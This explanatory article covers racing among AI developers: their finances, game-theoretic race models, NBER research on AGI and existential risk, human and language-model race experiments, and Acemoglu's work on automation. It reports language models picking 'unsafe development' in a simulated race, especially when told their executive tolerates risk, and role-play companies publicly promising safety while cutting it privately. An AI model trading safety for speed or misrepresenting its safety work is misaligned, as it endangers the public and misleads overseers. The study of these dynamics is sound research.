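# Strategic competition among AI developers: how the interests of a few firms shape what AI is built and who benefits

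## The firms, their incentives and the basic games

In strategic competition among AI developers, a handful of firms decide how fast to advance artificial intelligence, what to build with it and which laws to ask for, each considering what the others will do. The outcome affects many people who neither work for these firms nor buy from them. Two common claims about this competition are that racing makes firms trade safety for speed, and that profit draws AI away from the work most useful to the public. Two others concern the firms' warnings that AI could end in catastrophe. Some critics say these warnings shield the largest firms from competition, while other observers think they are sincere. All four claims could be true, since a sincere warning can still benefit the firm that gives it.

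### The firms and their money

A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three, "maybe three and a half". The three are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The half is xAI, owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind.

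All of them need compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of additional compute from SpaceX through 2029. The chips come from Nvidia and AMD or are designed by Amazon and Google. So Anthropic depends on firms that train rival models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its investors and customers, and Anthropic has warned its shareholders that these suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its plans from its orders.

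Developers can sell to businesses, consumers or governments, or they can use AI in their own operations, for instance to target advertising better. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI first grew by serving consumers and began showing them advertisements in February, but its president now says most of its revenue comes from sales to businesses (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

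Anthropic's accounts are the more detailed, because the firm had to publish them when it went public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported for Fortune that revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but that the firm still made an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the latest level would total $68 billion, less than the commitments due in the coming year.

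OpenAI is further from profit. It took in $10 billion over the same three months (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026) and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Landymore, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Investors have covered such gaps so far. Anthropic's share sale valued the firm at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026) and raised $81 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

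Anthropic owes much of this money even if its customers barely use its models, and most of those customers can leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the firm told investors. Any delay is very expensive for a developer in that position.

### Why so few firms compete

Training a frontier model has a large one-time cost, while answering each additional question costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $5 a year. One firm with 100 million customers spends $1.5 billion in the first year, or $15 a customer. If two firms each train a model and split those customers evenly, they spend $2.5 billion in total, or $25 a customer. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole quantity more cheaply than two could, that is, when C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of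 producing quantity Q.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI looks like such a market. Goldstein and Salib reply that the absolute cost of training matters less than its cost relative to demand. They note that OpenAI may have spent around $1 billion to train GPT-5 and expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. A market of that size has room for several firms.

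Newer accounts support part of each view. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). (Kahn gives a higher figure, $9.7 billion, for research computing and infrastructure.) A frontier developer therefore pays the "fixed" cost again with every generation of models. But Anthropic's revenue over those six months was $16.3 billion, so the cost has not outgrown the market, although it keeps out anyone who cannot raise billions of dollars before making a sale.

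Even a firm with enough money may not be able to get the chips it needs. Anthropic told investors that compute bought on short contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on this difference. A newcomer starts without the cheaper contracts and must buy from suppliers with stakes in its rivals. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a developer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Such deals may worsen the concentration in chips, cloud computing and models, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

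Goldstein and Salib think that user data gives leading AI developers much less of an advantage than it used to. Scholars once emphasized a feedback loop in which a popular product collects more conversations to train on, which improves the product and attracts more users, until no competitor can catch up. But developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This method depends more on well-designed problems than on having many users. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could matter again if models have to learn trades, such as an electrician's, by watching people at work.

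A developer's own models may create a stronger feedback loop. If the best model speeds up the research that produces the next one, a small lead can grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads this as Anthropic's core business plan and adds that the firm expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic is describing its future to investors in the filing, so it is better evidence of what the firm believes than of how large the effect will be. The belief alone is enough to create a race, a competition in which there is a reward for arriving before rivals.

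Switching costs, the trouble and expense of changing supplier, explain much less. Business customers can move their work to another model fairly easily, so Anthropic now offers them lower rates for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. If many accept, switching costs will rise.

### Pressure from cheaper models

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, so that others can run and modify the models. Goldstein and Salib argue that these open-weight models match the best models of about six months earlier at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI has said GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million.

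The comparison somewhat overstates how cheaply a follower can catch up, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Costs also generally fall more slowly than they did in this case. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model would cost about $600 million six months later and $125 million after two years. Fast following is cheap mainly for firms that accept a slightly weaker model or copy methods that others paid to discover.

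Competition still limits what the leaders can charge. Economic rent is income beyond what a worker, owner or firm would need to keep doing what it does now. If a developer would stay in business at $2 per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) and can charge $10 because no rival has an equal model, the other $8 is rent. An open-weight model of the same quality eliminates that rent. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 at its release in April 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August, and the price war has continued since. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A frontier developer therefore earns its rents in the months when it is ahead, which gives it a reason to hurry even if it has no hope of a lasting monopoly.

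So far, size has not determined which firms lead, either. Google was the obvious incumbent (a firm already established in a market) in 2017, when its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, but both did so with large investments from established technology companies.

### A game with two firms

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, the options each player has, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. For example, two developers, A and B, might each have to choose between being careful, by testing a model at length before release, and being fast.

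Suppose two firms compete for business worth 10 units. If they move at the same pace, each gets 5. If only one moves fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each firm that moves fast also creates a risk of a serious accident, which lowers both firms' expected payoffs by 2 units through lawsuits, lost trust and harm that their leaders would regret. These numbers are invented, and the payoffs are calculated from them. Each cell lists firm A's payoff first.

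| | B is careful | B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A is fast** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 from being careful and 6 from going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 from being careful and 1 from going fast. Going fast earns A one unit more whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms go fast and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 5 if both had been careful.

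That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by speeding up. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms can reach the outcome that is worse for both without being reckless or misinformed, since both see the danger and have already included it in their payoffs.

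The firms have counted only their own share of the accident risk, though. An externality is a harm or benefit to others that the actor does not count. When A goes fast, the 2 units of accident risk it imposes on B are an externality, and the table does not include harm to the public. If that harm is large, even the level of care that suits both firms may be less than everyone else would want.

The game changes if a firm that rushes while its rival takes care loses 2 more units, perhaps because a court treats the careful rival as proof that care was practicable, or because cautious customers leave. The lone fast firm then gets 4 instead of 6, and the other payoffs stay the same. If B is careful, A now prefers care, 5 to 4, so mutual care is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual speed is still one too, since a firm facing a fast rival gets 1 from speed and 0 from care. This is an assurance game, also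 known as a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on whether each firm trusts the other to be careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, care is worth 5p to A and speed is worth 4p + (1 − p), so A does better with care whenever p is above one half, whereas in the first game it did better with speed at any p.

Much of the argument over AI racing is a disagreement about how much a firm gains by moving fast when its rivals do not, which nobody has measured. Business and government customers tend to be more averse to risk than consumers, according to CNAS, and business customers now provide most of the revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This makes an assurance game more likely. Short-lived rents, enormous compute contracts and the hope of using one's own models to pull further ahead make a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Firms' stated intentions do not settle which game they are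 playing. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not slow down by itself, though it would if the whole industry did. A firm would take that position in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in an assurance game if it did not trust its rivals.

The table also simplifies the competition to two firms, two options and a single round. The formal race models in the next section vary the number of rivals and let each firm choose how much safety to give up.

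A law could produce the change from 6 to 4 by penalising haste. Other common rules, meaning limits that bind every developer at once, could do the same, and the 2026 proposals to slow AI down depend on such a rule. But firms that gain or lose by a rule will try to influence it. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, as when taxi owners persuade a city to freeze the number of taxi licences. A single AI rule, such as a costly testing requirement, might both make care stable between two large developers and keep a third from entering.

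### What "broadly beneficial" can mean

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That purpose covers at least three different things.

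The public benefits from AI systems that are safe, meaning that they do not cause serious accidents, help criminals or escape their operators' control. It also benefits from systems that are useful and widely available. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points to uses in healthcare, scientific research and education, but finds adoption very uneven. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Finally, the public benefits when income and power are widely spread, so that a few firms do not keep the gains for themselves or decide for everyone else.

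These aims conflict. Longer testing reduces accidents but delays a medical tool that would have helped patients. Open weights lower prices and give many people access to capable models, including people who remove the safeguards. With few developers, a government has fewer firms to supervise, but CNAS warns that a dominant developer could become too big to fail, and the government would then have less power over it.

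## The case that racing makes firms trade safety for speed

A developer usually chooses how much care to take. It can release a little sooner by shortening a round of testing by a week or leaving one risk unexamined. If its rivals do the same, it may have to cut again to keep its place. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal account of where this process stops. It began as a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

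### How much safety a lead can buy

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so any precaution a team takes reduces its speed by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losers picked.

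A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it dislikes a rival's safe win. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Enmity in this sense can come from money as well as hatred, so a firm that would go bankrupt by coming second has high enmity even towards a competitor it likes and trusts.

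Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader picks safety s. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can undercut. To overcome the leader's advantage it needs a safety level just below s − Δ, and its own AI then works with about that probability, so undercutting is worth almost s − Δ. The follower leaves the leader alone as long as

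s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't provoke the follower, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the best team and the second best.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by giving way and almost 0.4 by undercutting, so it would undercut. At 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 by giving way and just under 0.2 by undercutting, so it gives way. Both teams would prefer the leader to win with full safety, which would give them 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.4 and 0.2, but the leader cannot risk it because the follower would undercut.

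A lead of 0.4 would reduce the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Enmity of 1 would raise it to 80 per cent, and enmity of 0.2 or less would eliminate it. The game also has worse equilibria. If the follower chooses a safety level of 0.1, the leader has to lower its own to 0.3 to stay ahead, and then neither gains by changing its level alone. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest equilibrium, so their figures are optimistic.

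With a lead of 0.2, the leader could take a fifth of full precautions and still draw level with a rival that took none. Leads among frontier developers last for months, so the model implies little room for care unless full precautions also take only months. The model may exaggerate the problem because, in it, all safety work slows a team down. Some safety work helps sell a product, since business customers want AI systems that behave predictably, and a developer would do that work even in a close race.

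### Why more information can raise the risk

Real teams do not know exactly how far ahead they are, and one might expect better information to help. In this model it does harm. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own; or each team knows only its own; or everybody knows everything. Each capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and a larger µ means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

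| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In the first column, two teams that know nothing take full precautions. If they can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent.

A team that cannot see how close its rivals are has to average the effects of cutting safety over all the races it might be in. Lowering its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, where e is its enmity toward the other teams. But with n equal teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s =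 µ/(en), which is 1 for two teams with enmity 0.5 when µ = 1. A leader that can see a rival close behind, however, knows that it is in one of the few races a cut would decide.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most, and the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak. Adding teams intensifies competition but also makes a weak winner less likely, so extra teams reduce the danger if capability matters enough. In the other two cases, more teams always increase the danger.

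Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores with each release, and anyone can buy access to a rival's model, so they know much more about each other, except for what they have not yet released. Secrecy is not necessarily safer, however. Armstrong and colleagues note that it makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later model, finds that learning rivals' capabilities can either lower or raise the risk. Information about rivals' conduct may also have different effects from information about their strength. Fudenberg and Koh find in *Racing to Ruin* that a race can sustain itself when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped.

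Enmity is the easiest quantity in the model to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through shared technology, joint projects and mergers. Another option is a windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any extraordinary profit, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, firms that pledge before anyone has a clear lead can in theory reach full safety and also raise their own expected payoffs. But each firm would have to want to join regardless of what the others did, and the firms would have to trust one another to pay.

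### Racing for a prize of negative value

Armstrong and colleagues do not let a team stay out of the race, so they do not ask whether a team would be better off if nobody raced. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) take up that question in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research in May 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, either of which they call "doom".

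Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work makes doom less likely but delays arrival.

A firm has more reason to trade safety for speed when it has more rivals. Suppose that a firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A monopolist gains no advantage by moving 1 per cent faster, because it is already certain to win. With one equal rival, the same effort makes it about 0.5 per cent more likely to win, and with four equal rivals, about 0.8 per cent. In each case, it accepts the same extra danger if it wins. So if the same pool of money, chips and researchers is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes doom more likely when it arrives.

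Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms still race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from AGI.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, doom is worth −60 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 20 per cent whoever wins. With n equal firms, each has a 1/n chance of winning, so it expects 0.8 × 100/n − 0.2 × 60, or 80/n − 12. A firm that drops out alone gives up its chance of winning but still faces the 20 per cent chance of doom from the others, so it expects −12.

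| Number of firms | Expected value of racing | Expected value of dropping out alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 28 | −12 |
| 4 | 8 | −12 |
| 6 | 1.3 | −12 |
| 8 | −2 | −12 |

In this example, the critical size is between six and seven firms. With eight firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0, but dropping out would lower its own payoff by another 10 units without saving anyone. In the model, the chance of doom also rises with the number of firms, which would lower the critical size in this example.

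Explaining the result, Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors teach, that firms suffer a catastrophe whether or not they took part in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This reasoning depends on the race continuing unchanged after one firm leaves. If that firm was the most reckless competitor, or if its exit persuaded others to slow down, leaving would reduce the danger and be worth more than −12. A firm that says its absence would change nothing is making a factual claim about its rivals that may be wrong.

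### What extra resources do

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes doom less likely when AGI arrives if the market is below the critical size, but more likely if the market is above it.

The example suggests why. The more a firm gains by winning now instead of letting the race continue, the more safety it will give up. Winning now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 12 = 68. With four firms, continuing the race is worth 8, minus a discount for the wait. Extra resources shorten the wait, which makes continuing more valuable and gives the firm less reason to rush. With eight firms, continuing is worth −2, and the wait reduces that loss by postponing it. Extra resources bring the loss closer, which gives the firm more reason to rush.

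A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms, because it might take away resources that would have gone to safety. Whether three or four frontier developers are few enough for this to happen depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much their leaders would mind one. People in the industry disagree widely about how likely it is.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that three other policies can help under some conditions. One is consolidation, which reverses the effect of dividing resources among many firms. Dziuda suggests combining it with support for the remaining firms, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. Those firms would have good reason to favor this policy whether or not it improved safety.

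Another is a commitment device, anything that makes a firm's promise to go slowly credible. If rivals believe the promise, they have less reason to rush and should slow down too. One firm can therefore do more to improve matters alone in this model than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a rival's care gives a firm no reason to be careful. But a credible promise would be hard for a firm like Anthropic, whose spending commitments oblige it to grow quickly.

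The last is a cautious public developer. Adding a competitor normally speeds up the race, but a government project that spent most of its resources on safety would be a safer winner and could also encourage private firms to take more care. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Switzerland is developing something similar.

### Racing while asking for rules

Several heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophe and called for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. Critics see hypocrisy in this, but the model is another way to explain it.

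The eight firms in the earlier example each expect −2. If a law made all of them take enough care to cut the chance of doom from 20 to 5 per cent, each would expect 0.95 × 100/8 − 0.05 × 60, or about 8.9. Every firm would therefore want the law, but until it passed each would keep racing, because dropping out alone is worth −12. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that real firms' calls for common rules "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint", since a common limit also relieves the pressure to keep up.

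But by the same arithmetic, these firms have another, less attractive motive for wanting the law. If it also drove half of them out of the market, each survivor would expect 0.95 × 100/4 − 3 = 20.75, more than twice as much. A firm could ask for this law because it wanted safety, fewer competitors, or both. Racing while asking for rules is therefore poor evidence of whether a firm is sincere.

The finding that more firms mean more danger is also less secure than it looks. Polborn, who helped produce it, had published a model with a contrasting result the year before. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. The second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity,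 even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. Other economists, including Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, have also modeled the worry that firms will put market leadership ahead of safety. In all these models, rivalry can make firms accept risks that they would all prefer to avoid, but the models differ on what happens when more firms join the first two.

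### What people do in a race game

A model's results depend on its assumptions about how people choose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people actually do. It recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played one of two companies racing for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. When they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got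 50 each.

At the end of the race, a winner or joint winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a winner that had chosen unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

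Participants chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had announced in advance that they expected safer play at 90. The researchers also measured attitudes to risk beforehand by having each participant choose among six gambles, but these attitudes did not predict who would play unsafe.

The rules of the game may explain much of this. In a nine-round game against a rival that always plays safe, a participant who also plays safe throughout ties and earns 9 + 50 = 59. A participant who plays unsafe just once wins outright, and even in the 90 per cent group the chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so the expected payoff is about 99. Playing unsafe in every round would reduce it to about 12. In both the 60 and 90 per cent groups, the best reply to a safe rival is to be very slightly less safe. The game resembles Armstrong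 and colleagues' race in this respect, because the follower there also needs to be only slightly less safe than the leader.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Its members played unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference from the other two groups. But they took part later than the others, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of those in the 60 per cent group. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

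The results about rivalry come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. In the clearest result, when a participant had just played safe and the race was about level, the odds of switching to unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

Falling behind had a less consistent effect, and the paper's title overstates the evidence for it. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised a participant's odds of switching to unsafe play by about a third, but this estimate is barely significant, and it is not significant when first-round choices are excluded. By contrast, among participants who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to play unsafe again.

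Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players adopt successful strategies. At low risk, players who are always unsafe do best. At intermediate risk, players who start unsafe and then copy their rival's last move do best, and at high risk, those who start safe and then copy do best. The simulation fits the participants' choices best when players are slow to adopt successful strategies and often try something else.

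The experiment cannot show how much competition contributed to the unsafe play, which is a large gap in its evidence about firms. Every participant had a rival, and the rewards for beating that rival never changed, so there was no comparison group that developed alone or for a smaller prize. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI accident could harm competitors and the public. A firm might take more care on their behalf, or less because others would bear the harm. Participants played for about 20 minutes with a few pounds at stake, and had no regulators, employees or reputation to consider.

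### Language models in the same game

In August 2026 a group that included both researchers had language models play the game (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, *Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). They first reanalysed the human data and got almost the same estimates as the original study. They then ran 30 two-player races with each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
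| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average but plays differently from people. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5.4-nano's. Human participants also varied much more from one another than copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, which covered about seven in eight of the records they compared. People appeared in all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

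Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not one of the seven in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Those seven models are newer and may do better, but a model can make a plausible move without understanding its position.

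Telling a model that its company's executive was comfortable with risk, rather than averse to it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk had made no measurable difference.

Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players grew. Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret, because the larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions.

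These results matter to anyone who wants to use language models as cheap stand-ins for people in studies of competition, because their findings would depend on which model they picked. The results do not show how the companies behind the models behave, so Claude's caution and Gemini's risk-taking in a game are not evidence that Anthropic is cautious or that Google is reckless.

### Lessons from 43 role-playing games

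*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and technology companies in a race towards radically transformative AI. It is closer to the real setting than the online experiment because players can negotiate, spy, and make and break agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

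The companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players seldom managed to cooperate unless a government stepped in, by partnering with the companies or nationalising them. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, players found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common.

In the games, several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so the race had no single winner. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety when leads are small, as they were here. Games that ended well almost always needed coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

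The evidence behind these lessons is thin. It consists of what the game's three senior facilitators recalled in interviews with an independent expert, with no count of how many companies cut safety or how often a deal failed. The designers also built the game around race-like conditions, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is unsurprising that companies raced in it.

The gap between what companies in the exercise told governments and what they did is more informative, because the rules did not require it. Players with no money at stake found that a company could promise safety in public and cut it in private, as long as nobody could check. A real developer has the same opportunity wherever outsiders cannot see how it tests its models. But its employees may object or talk to the press, and courts can punish it for misleading investors. Players in an afternoon's exercise have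 little reason to fear either.

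## The case that profit directs AI away from the most useful work

AI developers choose what to build. They can train a model to do an accountant's job or to help the accountant, and they can look for medicines that will sell or for ways to prevent the most illness. Economists call this choice the direction of technology, as distinct from its speed. The race models leave it out by treating AI as a single prize that arrives sooner or later. Some economists argue that AI is taking a poor direction, because firms choose projects by what they can earn, and much of a technology's benefit or harm falls on people who never pay them.

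### How profit can pick the wrong project

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, notes that the same discoveries by Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch led to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly increased harvests, and to more powerful explosives, which killed millions of people. Sales are a poor guide to which innovations matter most. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and over $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established study shows that the supplements work.

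Profit can direct innovation to the wrong projects when the benefits to other people, which the developer ignores, differ from one project to another. Suppose an assistant for nurses would earn a developer 4 units of value and bring other people 6, while an automated call centre would earn 5 and bring other people 1. The developer builds the call centre, although the nurses' assistant is worth 10 in total and the call centre only 6. If the call centre also brought other people 6, it would be worth 11 and the developer would be right to build it. Society might still want more innovation of both kinds, but its direction would be correct.

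Acemoglu lists several reasons why innovation might not focus on the most useful technologies. Some technologies cause pollution that their substitutes don't. Some have higher markups, the gap between price and cost. Preventive medicine tends to have lower markups than treatments such as the melanoma drug Yervoy, which extends life by about four months and went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for a four-dose course. Researchers may also pursue prestige, markets don't account for inequality, and firms can fail to coordinate on a better approach. A small bias toward one field can grow because past advances in that field make the next ones easier.

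### Replacing people and creating work for them

For AI, the argument is mostly about jobs. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe production as a range of tasks, each done by people or by capital, such as machines and software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital. Other innovations create new tasks that people do better than capital. Computers, for example, created tasks in database design and computer security.

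Automation displaces workers from some tasks, but it also lowers production costs, which raises output and the demand for workers in the remaining tasks. Suppose an industry's output is worth 100 and its workers receive 60. If automation cuts their share to 50% of output and output rises to 105, they receive 52.5. Output would have to reach 120 for them to receive 60 again. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than people raise output little, so they are the most likely to reduce total pay. New tasks for people raise the workers' share again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

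In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One tells an untrained person with a screwdriver what to do, another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, and the third prepares mechanics to work on spacecraft. Each could be good for the airline or space company that buys it, but the first makes a mechanic's training nearly worthless. The diagnostic tool is better for mechanics in general, although it may expose experienced ones to competition from novices. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only technologies that create new tasks, such as the spacecraft tool, unambiguously good for workers.

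### When automation pays a firm but costs society

Suppose a worker costs W per hour, a machine costs M to do the same work, and the worker would produce V in the next-best job. A firm automates when M is less than W. Society gains only when M is less than V, because automation uses M of resources and frees a worker who produces V elsewhere. When M lies between V and W, the firm profits from automation that makes society worse off.

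Suppose a worker costs a firm $20 an hour but could earn only $14 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $19 an hour. The firm buys the machine and saves $1 an hour, while the worker moves to the $14 job and loses $6. Society spends $19 on the machine and gets $14 of extra output from the worker, so it is $5 worse off.

| Machine's cost per hour | Firm's gain | Worker's loss | Net result for society |
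| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $12 | $8 | $6 | $2 gain |
| $16 | $4 | $6 | $2 loss |
| $19 | $1 | $6 | $5 loss |
| $21 | None (it keeps the worker) | None | None |

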